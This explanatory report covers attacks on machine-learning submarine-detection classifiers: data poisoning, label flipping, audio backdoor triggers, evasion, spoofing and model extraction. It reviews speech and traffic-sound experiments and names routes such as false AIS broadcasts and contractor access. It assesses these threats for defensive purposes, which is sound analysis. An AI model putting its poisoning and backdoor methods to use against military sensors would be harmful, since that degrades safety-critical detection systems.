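# Cyberattacks on machine-learning submarine detection: attack classes and defences

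## How a machine-learning submarine detector works and how it could be attacked

Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, tracking and countering submarines from ships, aircraft, other submarines and fixed sensors. Navies search mainly with sonar because seawater absorbs light and radio waves over short distances, while low-frequency sound can carry for hundreds of kilometres. Trained operators have traditionally distinguished the faint noise of a submarine from the sounds of waves, whales and merchant ships by ear and by eye. Navies are now testing machine-learning models to help operators do this faster and across more sensors at once. These models learn from labelled recordings to tell different kinds of sound apart.

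Sonar could be deceived long before machine learning. Submarines carry decoys, and a noisy ship can mask a quiet one. Machine learning adds new ways to attack a detector. A trained model depends on the recordings and labels that engineers gave it, so anyone who corrupts those can change how it behaves. Researchers working on images and speech have also found that small, computed changes to an input can make a trained model give the wrong answer. Either attack, if successful, could make a submarine detector miss a submarine, report submarines that are not there, or err so often that its operators stop trusting it.

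### From the water to the operator's screen

Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance to the target but also reveals the sender. With passive sonar, a crew only listens for the sounds a vessel makes. This keeps the crew hidden, but they know the direction of a sound much better than its distance. Machine learning can help most with passive sonar, where the hard part is telling faint sounds apart.

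If a submarine's seven-bladed propeller turns twice a second, its blades disturb the water 14 times a second and produce a tone at 14 hertz, with fainter tones at multiples of that frequency. Pumps and generators add their own tones, and water rushing past the hull adds a hiss across many frequencies. Together these sounds make up the submarine's acoustic signature. Designers suppress it with rubber tiles on the hull and damping materials around the machinery, so a distant sensor may receive only a few weak tones in a lot of noise.

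Hunting a submarine takes two steps, according to Scott Minium, a former commander at the US Navy's Submarine Squadron 15 in Guam. The hunter first detects a signature that might belong to a submarine, then compares it with known signatures to decide whether it does (Natasha Bajema, *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth*, Foreign Policy, 2024). In a machine-learning detector, these steps are spread over a pipeline that runs from the sensor through signal processing, a classifier and a tracker to the operator. The pipeline also includes training and updating the model.

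The sensor is a hydrophone, an underwater microphone that turns pressure changes into an electrical signal. Ships and submarines tow long lines of hydrophones, and navies fix others to the seabed. Aircraft drop sonobuoys, expendable floating sensors that radio underwater sound to an aircraft or ship. This radio link is one of the few parts of the detection system that an outsider can reach without touching any equipment.

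Whether the 14-hertz tone is detectable at all follows from the passive sonar equation, a balance sheet in decibels:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

SL is the source level (how loud the submarine is), TL the transmission loss on the way to the sensor, NL the noise level around the sensor, and AG the gain from combining several hydrophones. DT, the detection threshold, is the margin over the noise that the rest of the system needs to detect a submarine with a chosen reliability. When the signal excess SE is above zero, the system will probably detect the submarine. Quiet engineering lowers SL. Noise-making drones, one of the countermeasures in Bajema's article, raise NL. A good classifier lowers DT because it can pick out a submarine at a smaller margin over the noise. If it lowered DT by three decibels in water where sound spreads equally in all directions, the detection range would grow by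 a factor of 10^(3/20), or about 1.4, and the area that one sensor covers would roughly double. Real oceans bend and trap sound, so the true figure varies a great deal, but the example gives a rough idea of how much a modest improvement in classification could help.

The gain AG comes from beamforming, which combines the signals from several hydrophones to favour sound from one direction. If two hydrophones are five metres apart and a sound arrives at 30 degrees from the perpendicular to the line between them, it travels an extra 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 metres to reach the farther one, which takes 1.7 milliseconds at about 1,500 metres a second. The processor delays the nearer hydrophone's signal by that amount and adds the two. Sound from the chosen direction then adds in step, while sound from elsewhere partly cancels. With M hydrophones and noise that differs from one to the next, the gain is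 10 log₁₀ M decibels, so a hundred hydrophones give 20 decibels. A single sonobuoy is too small to form narrow beams, but directional types use paired sensors and a compass to get a rough bearing, and the crew fixes a position by crossing the bearings from several buoys.

Next the processor turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy at each frequency changes over time. Sonar classifiers usually take spectrograms as input. To make one, the processor cuts the signal into short overlapping windows, computes the energy at each frequency in each window, and lays the results side by side. A steady propeller tone appears as a straight line, which bends when the speed changes. Longer windows separate close tones better but blur anything that changes quickly. A four-second window can separate tones a quarter of a hertz apart, while a half-second window can only separate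 tones about two hertz apart.

The classifier is the trained model that assigns a sound to a class, such as submarine, merchant ship or background. In published work it is often a neural network of the kind used to recognise photographs, applied to spectrograms. It computes a score for each class, and the system reports a submarine when the submarine score passes a threshold. The detection probability is the share of cases with a submarine in which the system reports one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a submarine in which it does. Lowering the threshold raises both. Judging a detector requires both numbers, since one that always reported a submarine would have a perfect detection probability. Because submarines are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false reports than true ones.

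A tracker joins the separate reports into the path of one moving object. A common rule opens a track only after several detections within a short period and keeps it open through a few misses. This makes an attack harder than laboratory results on single recordings might suggest, because hiding a submarine has to work in window after window, and a phantom submarine has to move like a real one. A trained operator then sees the track and can look at the spectrogram, listen to the sound and compare it with data from other sensors before deciding whether to send a helicopter, drop more buoys or do nothing.

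### The training loop

A classifier has to learn before any of this can work. Engineers collect recordings, attach a label to each, cut them into spectrograms and train the model. In the usual method, supervised learning, training searches for the model parameters θ that make the average error over N examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a spectrogram, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output and L a penalty for disagreement between the two. Nothing in this formula checks whether a label is true. A merchant ship's label on a submarine recording pulls the parameters toward the wrong answer exactly as a correct label pulls them toward the right one, and data poisoning exploits that fact.

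Engineers then test the model on recordings that they kept out of training, deploy it, and retrain it when conditions change. If pieces of one long recording of the same ship end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising that ship on that day, and the score will overstate how well the model performs at sea.

Outside navies, researchers mostly train and test on two public collections of ship noise. ShipsEar, released by a Spanish group in 2016, has 90 recordings of background noise and 11 types of vessel from Spain's Atlantic coast. DeepShip, from 2021, is larger, with about 47 hours of sound from 265 cargo ships, tankers, passenger ships and tugs off the west coast of Canada. Neither collection includes a submarine, so a published attack on a classifier trained with them is evidence only about telling surface ships apart, such as a tug from a tanker. Whether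 the same attack would work when the target is a quiet submarine in deep water is an open question.

Labelled submarine recordings are scarce, partly because there are few submarines. By Foreign Policy's 2024 count, the Chinese navy operated 12 nuclear-powered submarines, while the DeepShip dataset contains recordings of 265 different ships. Submarine builders and crews also try to prevent anyone from recording their boats. Even when a recording exists, it is harder to label. Researchers can identify a merchant ship in a recording from the identity it broadcasts by radio, but a submerged submarine sends no such signal, so its label comes from an exercise with a friendly boat or from an analyst's judgement.

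The recordings that do exist are secret because each one reveals how a submarine sounds and how well the navy that recorded it can listen. Secrecy protects the data from outsiders but also prevents outsiders from checking them. In a small collection, a few bad examples make up a larger share of the data from which the model learns a class.

### SensorMAX

The clearest public example of the whole loop is SensorMAX, which the US Navy and its maker, Lockheed Martin, tested off Hawaii in July 2026 during RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys and fed the sound to SensorMAX, which monitored it and helped the crews identify targets. The company says a crew could manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with older equipment. When operators came across a new target, they labelled its noise signature,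 retrained the model on the new data and sent a small update back to the helicopter over an encrypted link.

Lockheed Martin says retraining takes under five minutes per iteration. That excludes the time needed to record a new sound and the time a person needs to identify it, and identification may well be the slow part. When the system cannot classify something, operators send it to a ground station for further analysis, according to New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026*.

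Navies want to retrain models quickly because sea conditions keep changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* lists ocean conditions, platform characteristics and sensor performance among the causes of variation in acoustic signatures. A classifier that worked in the Atlantic in March may do badly off Hawaii in August. Small models make frequent updates practical. On its product page, *SensorMAX*, Lockheed Martin says that a classifier takes up less than a megabyte and that consumer-grade graphics processors can retrain it without a data centre. At four bytes per parameter, a megabyte holds about 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards and small enough to send over a military radio link. The small size would also make a classifier easy to copy for anyone who gained access to the file.

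The evidence so far on how well the system works comes from Lockheed Martin. Richard Whitfield, a systems engineer at the company, told Janes, a defence publisher, that in an earlier trial against a standard training target his team saved seven and a half minutes in the initial detection phase, compared with the five or so it had expected, as Fabey reports in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*. Whitfield considers the system ready for operational use, but US Navy officials are not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine warfare technology. Lockheed Martin's release and product page give neither a detection probability nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the crew gained speed by accepting more false alarms. Other programmes appear less advanced, judging by public information. In an undated briefing, the Royal Australian Air Force said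 that submarine-detection algorithms from AUKUS, the security pact of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, were not yet in use on British P-8 patrol aircraft.

SensorMAX also shows a conflict between speed and security. Lockheed Martin names four steps in its loop: capture, label, retrain and deploy. It does not name testing, though it may well check each update before sending it, and it advertises a full record of where its training data came from. Still, a loop that takes minutes leaves little time for an independent test, and encrypting the link does not stop a badly trained model from being sent. In principle, a sonobuoy could pick up a sound that an adversary put in the water, an operator could label it, and retraining on it could alter the classifier, all within a single mission. Nobody has publicly shown this against SensorMAX.

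### Sorting the attacks

The standard vocabulary for such attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), whose current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. The report covers machine learning in general, and most of its examples involve images and text, so its classes need some adjustment for sonar. The table applies them to the submarine-detection pipeline.

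| Stage | What the attacker does | Class of attack | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and labelling | Adds false training examples or changes labels | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Missed submarine, or general unreliability |
| Training code, model file or update | Alters the code or the model's parameters | Model poisoning, supply-chain attack | Missed submarine |
| Water around the sensor | Emits sound designed to mislead the classifier | Physically realizable evasion | Missed submarine or false alarms |
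| Sensor or radio link | Replaces or injects sensor data | Spoofing | False alarms or missed submarine |
| Digital input to the classifier | Adds a small computed change | Evasion by adversarial perturbation | Missed submarine or false alarms |
| Deployed model | Queries the model or copies it | Model extraction and other privacy attacks | Stolen knowledge |

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data or inserted into a model, that causes a chosen error only when a trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the rule during training and present the trigger later. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor. To use one against a submarine detector, the attacker would have to produce the trigger in the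 water near the submarine, months or years after planting the rule.

Spoofing does not fit the taxonomy well. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity. A false signal on a sonobuoy's radio link would also mislead a sonar display that uses no machine learning. The table still includes spoofing because a submarine detector is only as reliable as the data it receives, and an attacker will presumably take the easiest route.

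The NIST goals are integrity violations (the model gives the answer the attacker wants), availability breakdowns (users cannot get reliable service in time) and privacy compromises (information leaks out of the model). A missed submarine or a single false alarm is an integrity violation. A steady stream of false alarms gradually becomes a loss of availability, because a crew busy investigating them has no attention left for real contacts. P.W. Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Foreign Policy that creating false targets is also useful because the hunters who pursue them reveal themselves and may waste expensive weapons.

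Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that steal information, including membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given recording was in the training set, and model extraction, which copies the model. If a navy learned through membership inference that a rival's classifier had been trained on a recording of the navy's newest submarine, that would be highly valuable intelligence, even if the navy never tried to fool the classifier.

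Of these aims, causing a missed detection gets the most attention. RAND, an American research organisation, focused on stealth attacks in its study of whether adversarial attacks on military AI are operationally feasible, and gave the example of an enemy causing false negatives in US Department of Defense systems. This focus makes sense where one undetected submarine can sink a ship. But false alarms may be easier to cause, because the attacker only has to produce something the model will classify as a submarine, rather than overcome the evidence that a real submarine keeps producing.

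### Access and knowledge

Logical access is the ability to change the model's digital input directly. Physical access, in this field, is the ability to influence that input only through the sensor's surroundings, for instance by emitting sound. It does not have its everyday meaning of being in the room with the computer. NIST does not use this pair of terms. Its closest terms are "testing data control", the ability to alter what a deployed model receives, and "physically realizable attacks", which work through objects in the real world.

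An attacker with logical access can change each point of a spectrogram by an exact amount. Physical access gives much less control, because the attacker's sound must cross the water, arrive by several paths at slightly different times, mix with noise, and pass through beamforming and conversion to a spectrogram before it reaches the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe physical attacks on image models that used printed eyeglass frames against face recognition and stickers against road-sign recognition, and they note that attacks on object detectors had to survive changes of distance, angle and lighting. These attacks show that trained models can be attacked physically, but the ocean distorts sound in its own ways, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work on sonar.

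Logical access is powerful but requires someone inside the system. Bryan Clark, a naval expert at the Hudson Institute, told Foreign Policy that an adversary who wanted to poison training data would probably need physical access (in the everyday sense) to get around firewalled systems. He added that radio transmissions could also attack a network and insert bad data at the source. An intruder already inside might have simpler options than a computed perturbation, such as shutting the detector down, but the crew would notice a shutdown. A subtle change is attractive because the system still looks normal. Singer described the same idea for whole sensor networks, which an enemy might take over while they still appeared to be working.

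An attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model as well as what they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a black-box attack they don't know its inner workings. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters, or have similar training data. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that the model misclassifies.

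That judgement assumes that outsiders can query the model, as they can with commercial cloud models, but they cannot query a navy's classifier. The closest a submarine could come would be to make a noise and see whether anyone pursues it. This would be slow and dangerous, and the result would reflect the hunting crew's decisions as well as the classifier's output. Capturing a sonobuoy would not help much either if the classifier runs aboard the aircraft, as it did in the SensorMAX trial.

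A transfer attack is more plausible. The attacker trains a substitute model on their own recordings, designs an attack using full knowledge of that model, and then tries it on the real one. This often works in image recognition, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. For sonar, success should depend on how closely the attacker's recordings resemble the defender's, so keeping the defender's recordings secret helps. Secrecy offers less protection against a spy, a compromised supplier or the capture of an aircraft with the model aboard, any of which could turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one. White-box experiments are therefore still useful as tests of the worst case, but their success rates should not be read as the probability that an enemy submarine would escape detection.

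### What is at stake

Bajema's article treats cyberattacks as one of several ways for a navy to protect its submarines as detection improves. Experts in the article suggest that navies might use disguised noise, decoy drones, attacks on key points of a sensor network, false signals and poisoned training data. The article reports no case in which anyone used these methods against an ASW model.

Minium argues that AI can help only if the hunter already knows what to look for, so a submarine that changes its signature and escapes classification is safe from detection. This is probably true of a fixed model that nobody monitors. It is less convincing for a system like SensorMAX, where operators send unfamiliar sounds for analysis and the model can learn them soon afterwards. Retraining makes a changed signature less effective as a disguise, but it also lets an attacker target the labels and recordings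 used in the next update.

How much these attacks matter depends on how much machine learning improves detection, and experts disagree about that. ANU Reporter, a magazine of the Australian National University, published an assessment in 2023 that the oceans are at least likely (75 per cent) to become transparent by the 2050s. The argument that AI will have a large effect rests partly on its use in combining data from different sensors. A writer at City St George's, University of London, argued in 2025 that an acoustic anomaly may mean little by itself but can become a confident detection when combined with other data.

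In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) is more sceptical that the technologies cited in this debate could expose ballistic missile submarines, which carry nuclear weapons and deter attack because an enemy cannot find them. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar processing can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. In the abstract for his MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausible advances. He bases his view of AI on the unclassified literature, so it would not account for a secret breakthrough.

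Stefanick (2025) adds that geography and oceanography favour the defender, and that new undersea technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over an extended time. If so, an attack on a detection model could have the opposite effect from the one Bajema's experts discuss. A navy that uses such models to spot hunters near its own missile submarines would lose some of the protection those submarines have.

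Sanchez's finding and the sonar equation together put a rough limit on what sabotage can achieve. If the classifier adds a modest gain to methods that already work, an attack that only disables it sends the crew back to those methods. The loss could be larger if the crew doesn't notice the attack and keeps treating a lack of detections as evidence that no submarine is there. It could also be larger if the crew has come to depend on the model. A helicopter that monitors eight buoys with SensorMAX, where older equipment allowed four, would have to give up half its coverage or double its workload.

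Less is publicly known about China's work. Chinese media claimed in 2025 that researchers had developed an AI system that evaluates sonobuoy data together with water temperature and salinity, according to Michael Peck's Military Times report on the RIMPAC trial. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Horowitz (2026) said that public information on Chinese undersea modernisation is limited and that his own conclusions are tentative.

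### The public record

None of these works reports a confirmed attack on an ASW model. The real-world cases of evasion that Vassilev and colleagues discuss involve face recognition and the detection of fraudulent web pages and malicious software. In the web-page case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which was enough without computing optimal perturbations. A submarine crew that changes speed, hides behind a merchant ship or plays recorded noise may likewise achieve more than an elaborate mathematical attack, and such tricks would leave little evidence that they were aimed at a machine-learning model.

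The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Navies have good reason to keep quiet about a successful attack, whether they carried it out or suffered it, and they may not recognise one. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) addresses how to detect anything that degrades an otherwise working naval sensor, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and physical attacks. Attacks on a classifier are harder to recognise because it makes mistakes even when nobody interferes with it. After a missed submarine, a navy would have to work out whether the cause was an unusual layer of warm water, a gap in the training data or an enemy.

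For now, the public evidence comes from laboratory studies, simulation and analogy with speech, images and radio. It is stronger for some classes of attack than for others, depending mainly on whether the experimenters used underwater sound, whether they transmitted it through water, and how much they assumed the attacker knew.

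## Poisoned training data and false labels

Data poisoning means corrupting training examples or their labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack happens before the detector goes to sea, perhaps years before, and the attacker never needs access to the finished system. In laboratory tests it has worked on classifiers of speech, voices and road traffic, often with less than 1% of the training examples corrupted. No open preprint appears to report a poisoning or backdoor experiment on sonar or ship noise, though a journal article or secret study may exist. Any estimate of what poisoning could do to a submarine detector therefore relies on experiments with other kinds of sound.

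### Three forms of poisoning

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, write the poisoned training set in a way that covers all the main forms. Start with a clean set D of N examples, each a sound x with a label y. The attacker leaves a part of it, D_b, alone and changes the rest:

D̂ = D_b ∪ D_p, where D_p = {(G_x(x), G_y(y)) : (x, y) is in D but not in D_b}

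G_x is the attacker's change to the sound, and G_y is the change to the label. Engineers then train on D̂ as usual.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the label, y. For example, someone with access to a navy's label file could change the label on some submarine recordings to "merchant ship". The trained model may then miss submarines that sound similar, and the submarines don't have to do anything. However, correctly labelled recordings of the same kind of submarine still train the model to classify it correctly, which works against the attacker.

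The attacker can also alter the sound and leave the label correct, which researchers call a clean-label attack. An analyst who plays a recording labelled "merchant ship" hears a merchant ship and finds nothing to correct. In image recognition, Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that a slightly altered picture can look like one object to a person while the network represents it internally much like a different object. Training on that picture with its correct label shifts the boundary between the two classes, so the model misclassifies a specific image chosen by the attacker.

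A backdoor attack usually changes both the recordings and their labels. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a tone or a click, adds it to recordings from several classes and gives them all the same target label, for example "background". During training, the model learns that the trigger predicts this label better than anything else in the sound. After deployment, it works normally on recordings without the trigger but labels any recording that contains it as "background". In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to recordings that already belong to the target class. Cai and colleagues explain that this is harder because the model can learn the class from its genuine features without relying on the trigger.

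Researchers judge these attacks by three numbers. The poisoning rate γ is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. Accuracy on clean data is the share of unaltered test examples that the poisoned model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay as high as it would have been without the attack. The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of test examples with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. For a backdoor that makes the model label submarines as background, this would be the share of trigger-emitting submarines that the system misses, and a fair measure would subtract those it would have missed anyway. Label flipping uses no trigger, so its success rate is the share of ordinary examples from the victim class that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

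Testing a model on clean data exposes crude poisoning attacks because they lower its accuracy. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an intruder who fills one class with junk data so that the model can no longer recognise that class. The attack is easy to detect because the model's validation accuracy on the class is poor.

### Backdoors in speech and voice recognition

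Koffas, Conti and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with an inaudible trigger in *Can You Hear It?* (2021). They took one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "on" and "off", added a 21-kilohertz tone to a few of them, relabelled those clips as one target word, and trained three neural networks on the data. They used two versions of the dataset, one with 10 words and 21,312 clips and the other with 30 words and 58,252 clips. The attack's success rate reached 100% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. Twenty poisoned clips were enough for a high success rate if the tone lasted at least a quarter of a second, but a 20-millisecond tone needed about 200 clips. Testing accuracy on clean clips would not have revealed the attack. On the ten-word set, the smaller of the two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, classified 90.13% of clean clips correctly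 without poison and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. The third network, which was recurrent, was noticeably harder to poison.

Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used rain, a whistle and birdsong as triggers, reasoning that an everyday sound attracts no attention and can set off the backdoor without the attacker playing anything. Cai and colleagues used triggers that change the whole recording. One attack raised the pitch of the speech by five semitones and hid a short high note in its loudest part, and the other converted the speaker's voice into someone else's. Ten listeners rated nearly all the results as natural.

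Speaker recognition, where each class is a person, has received more attention since. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers, placing them at random points in recordings of 5,994 speakers. With one click and one target speaker, the attack succeeded in 97.49% of cases, and accuracy on clean data fell from 92.17% to 92.14%. With 50 clicks for 50 speakers, average success dropped to between 60% and 69%, although the attackers had poisoned 16.63% of the data.

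| Experiment | Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Success, trigger added digitally | Success, trigger recorded through air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | 21-kilohertz tone | Under 1% | Up to 100% | Over 80% at up to 1 m, in silence only |
| Xin and colleagues | Rain, whistle, birdsong | 5% | 96% to nearly 100% | Described as high, with cicadas as trigger |
| Cai and colleagues | Raised pitch | 1% | 90% to 97% | 53% at 0.5 m |
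| Cai and colleagues | Changed voice | 1% | 92% to nearly 100% | 80% at 0.5 m |
| Fortier and colleagues | Click | 0.85% | 97% | Not tested |

The last column matters most for sonar. When Koffas and colleagues played their tone to a phone running a poisoned model, the tone worked only in a quiet room because speech drowned it out. When they played it through a laptop, it worked only if the phone was right beside the laptop.

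Reusing a poisoned model for a new task also weakens its backdoor. Fortier and colleagues reused theirs for speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, including people who were not in the training data. The attack's success rate was mostly below 20%. It exceeded 90% for some pairs in which the victim's voice closely resembled a voice in the training data, but few people had such a close match.

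In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025), Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues combined a pitch-based backdoor with a simpler attack that replaces some of a user's genuine recordings with other recordings under the same name. They limited each attack to 5% of the data because they considered the 50% assumed in earlier work unrealistic, and they reported a 95% attack success rate before any defence. Work in 2026 includes methods for finding such backdoors, and one of them, *STEP* (2026), cites at least a dozen audio backdoor attacks.

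### Trucks that became cars

The nearest published case to poisoning a ship-noise classifier is an attack on a road-traffic classifier, which also recognises engines by their sound and learns from many examples of a few common types and few examples of the rest. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) used about 9,600 recordings from junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of them and trucks 2.7%, which left only about 182 trucks for training. Dahme relabelled 48 of these trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the collection but about 26% of the training trucks. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

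Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of poisoning because it averages the accuracies on each class, weighted by the class's share β of the test set. If a model goes from recognising every member of a class to recognising none, overall accuracy drops by only β. If 2% of the test recordings are submarines, a detector could lose every submarine and its accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a drop that small. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, trained one network three times on the DeepShip recordings of merchant vessels, and its accuracy averaged 65.6% with a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

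This bound holds for any classifier, but the experiment behind it is weak evidence. A model that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, so 87.6% shows little skill. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, missing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet Dahme reports no drop. The clean model may already have been misclassifying trucks in some other way. Dahme also reports a run with 192 flipped truck labels, which is more than the number of trucks available for training. The work is a single-author preprint and needs independent replication before anyone relies on its figures.

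Dahme also tried a backdoor, a small bright square in the corner of the spectrogram. It made no difference, because the relabelling had already caused the model to miss 94.87% of trucks, and it missed the same share when the square was present. An attacker would probably see this as a failure, because the advantage of a backdoor is that the model still passes tests without the trigger, and this model would fail any test that measures accuracy on trucks separately.

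### What does not carry over to sonar

The ultrasonic trigger is the easiest to rule out. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 21-kilohertz tone needs more than 42,000 samples a second. When Xin and colleagues tried the same tone on speech sampled at 16 kilohertz, success fell to 14.58% on one network and 2.45% on another. Their description of the setup swaps the sampling rates of their two datasets, so this result is somewhat uncertain. The public ShipsEar recordings would only just preserve such a tone, since their sampling rate is 52,734 hertz according to *Advancing Robust Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition through Multi-task Learning and Multi-Gate Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). But Cao and colleagues resample their recordings to 32 kilohertz and then to 16 for pre-training, which removes everything above 8 kilohertz. Seawater would also weaken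 the tone, because it absorbs a few decibels per kilometre at 21 kilohertz, compared with about a thousandth of a decibel at 100 hertz.

A sonar trigger would therefore have to use the low frequencies where ships make noise and operators look for it. Making the trigger inaudible would not help much, because sonar operators watch spectrograms, and Cai and colleagues point out that the ultrasonic trigger is easy to see on one.

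Loudness is a bigger obstacle. Fortier and colleagues got their best results with clicks as loud as the average speech. In a model trained on clicks of varying loudness, success fell to 84.83% when the clicks had half the power of the speech. A submarine that emitted a trigger as strong as its own noise would double its sound energy, raising its source level by three decibels. By the rule of thumb from the sonar equation, any listener the backdoor did not fool could then hear the submarine from about 1.4 times as far away.

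Distance also changes the trigger. Even with the microphone half a metre from the speaker, Cai and colleagues' pitch-based attack worked only about half the time. In open water, spreading alone weakens the sound by another 66 decibels between half a metre and one kilometre. Reflections from the surface and the seabed also add several delayed copies of each sound, which would smear a 220-millisecond click. A steady low tone would survive better, but passing ships produce such tones all the time, and some would set off the backdoor by accident.

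A natural trigger such as rain can make it easier to attack a voice assistant through a backdoor. But if rain made a submarine detector miss submarines, it would miss all of them, including friendly ones used for tests, and someone would eventually connect the missed detections with the weather. A pitch shift could also act as a trigger, because a vessel's propeller tones rise when it speeds up, but any vessel that sped up by the right amount could then activate the backdoor. The backdoor would also have to keep working for much longer than a one-second voice command lasts, since a tracker needs only a few detections to open a track.

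Koffas et al. and Xin et al. justify their attacks by pointing to volunteer-built speech datasets that anyone can contribute to online. Navies, however, keep their submarine recordings secret, so an outsider cannot easily judge whether a planted example would remain in the training data.

The learning probably does carry over to sonar, because sonar classifiers are often the same kinds of network, fed with similar pictures of sound and trained with the same formula. A network that learns a spurious rule from 80 clips of speech would probably also learn one from 80 recordings of ships, provided that the pattern behind the rule is still present in the sound that reaches the sensor.

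### Routes into undersea data

Much of the training data used outside navies comes from the archive of Ocean Networks Canada, an observatory run by the University of Victoria. Cao and colleagues built their 4,521-hour collection from this archive, and they list DeepShip and three other collections that also draw on it. A corrupted recording there could end up in several datasets. It is less clear whether navies train on such data. A navy might train a network on public ship noise and then adapt it with a smaller number of secret recordings, and Cao and colleagues found that the first step improves results on small collections in some cases. They do that step without labels, so flipped labels could not affect it, but altered recordings could.

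In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that shared datasets, pre-trained models and outside tools give an adversary a way into classified systems without a break-in. His argument is plausible, but none of his four real cases (a chatbot, edits to Wikipedia and a large image collection, a Russian propaganda network, and a study of drug dosing) involves a military sensor. He also notes that a poisoned satellite classifier might run for months because nobody can easily check what it gets wrong. The same is true of a submarine detector if the submarines it misses never come to light.

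Attackers could also poison the data through a contractor. A company that stores, cuts up or labels a navy's recordings has the access Dahme assumes his attacker has, since it can write to a stage of the training process that nobody verifies. Dahme rates label files and the lists that divide data into training and test sets as highly exposed to flipped labels. So far, no public source documents an attack through a contractor's sonar recordings, so this risk is inferred from how other industries handle data.

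#### Labels from ships' radio broadcasts

Researchers identify the merchant ships in their recordings using radio broadcasts from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The broadcasts give each ship's identity, type and position. To turn them into labels, Cao and colleagues divide time into 30-second intervals. If exactly one broadcasting ship is moving within two kilometres of the hydrophone, they label the interval with that ship's identity and type. If no ship is broadcasting within 50 kilometres, they label it "no-ship". The filters they describe check position, speed and timing, but none compares the sound with the ship type claimed in the broadcast.

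AIS messages carry no proof that they are true, and crews enter the ship type themselves. A ship that broadcasts a false type would put its sound into the wrong class. A false position could attach a ship's label to a recording of empty water. A submerged submarine or a ship with its transmitter off would end up among the background recordings if no other ship was broadcasting nearby. If a submarine passed close to a hydrophone at the same time as a tanker, its sound would be in a recording labelled "tanker".

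Researchers know that AIS labels miss some ships. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026) includes 692,927 recordings without an AIS contact and warns that a ship may have been present without reporting itself. It screens those recordings for unusual spectra, which should catch a loud ship more readily than a quiet submarine. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning about their no-ship label. That class contains only 7.4 hours of sound, so a tenth of it would be mislabelled if 44 minutes of clips had an unreported vessel nearby. The size of these collections makes manual checks difficult, and *From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026) describes a database that applies AIS labels to terabytes of recordings.

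Public sources document both the use of AIS data to label recordings and the accidental errors this introduces. Nobody seems to have reported an attacker broadcasting false AIS data to corrupt a training set, so the idea that someone might do this is an inference. Labels for naval recordings of submarines would not depend on AIS, but a navy that needs thousands of hours of merchant traffic and background noise for the other classes has few other ways to label them.

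#### A vessel that knows it is being recorded

A rival could also poison the training data without access to it. Navies record each other's submarines when they get the chance, and a crew that suspects it is being recorded could run different machinery, change speed or play an added tone. The recording would be correctly labelled, but the classifier would learn a signature that the submarine can later stop producing, and it might then fail to detect the submarine.

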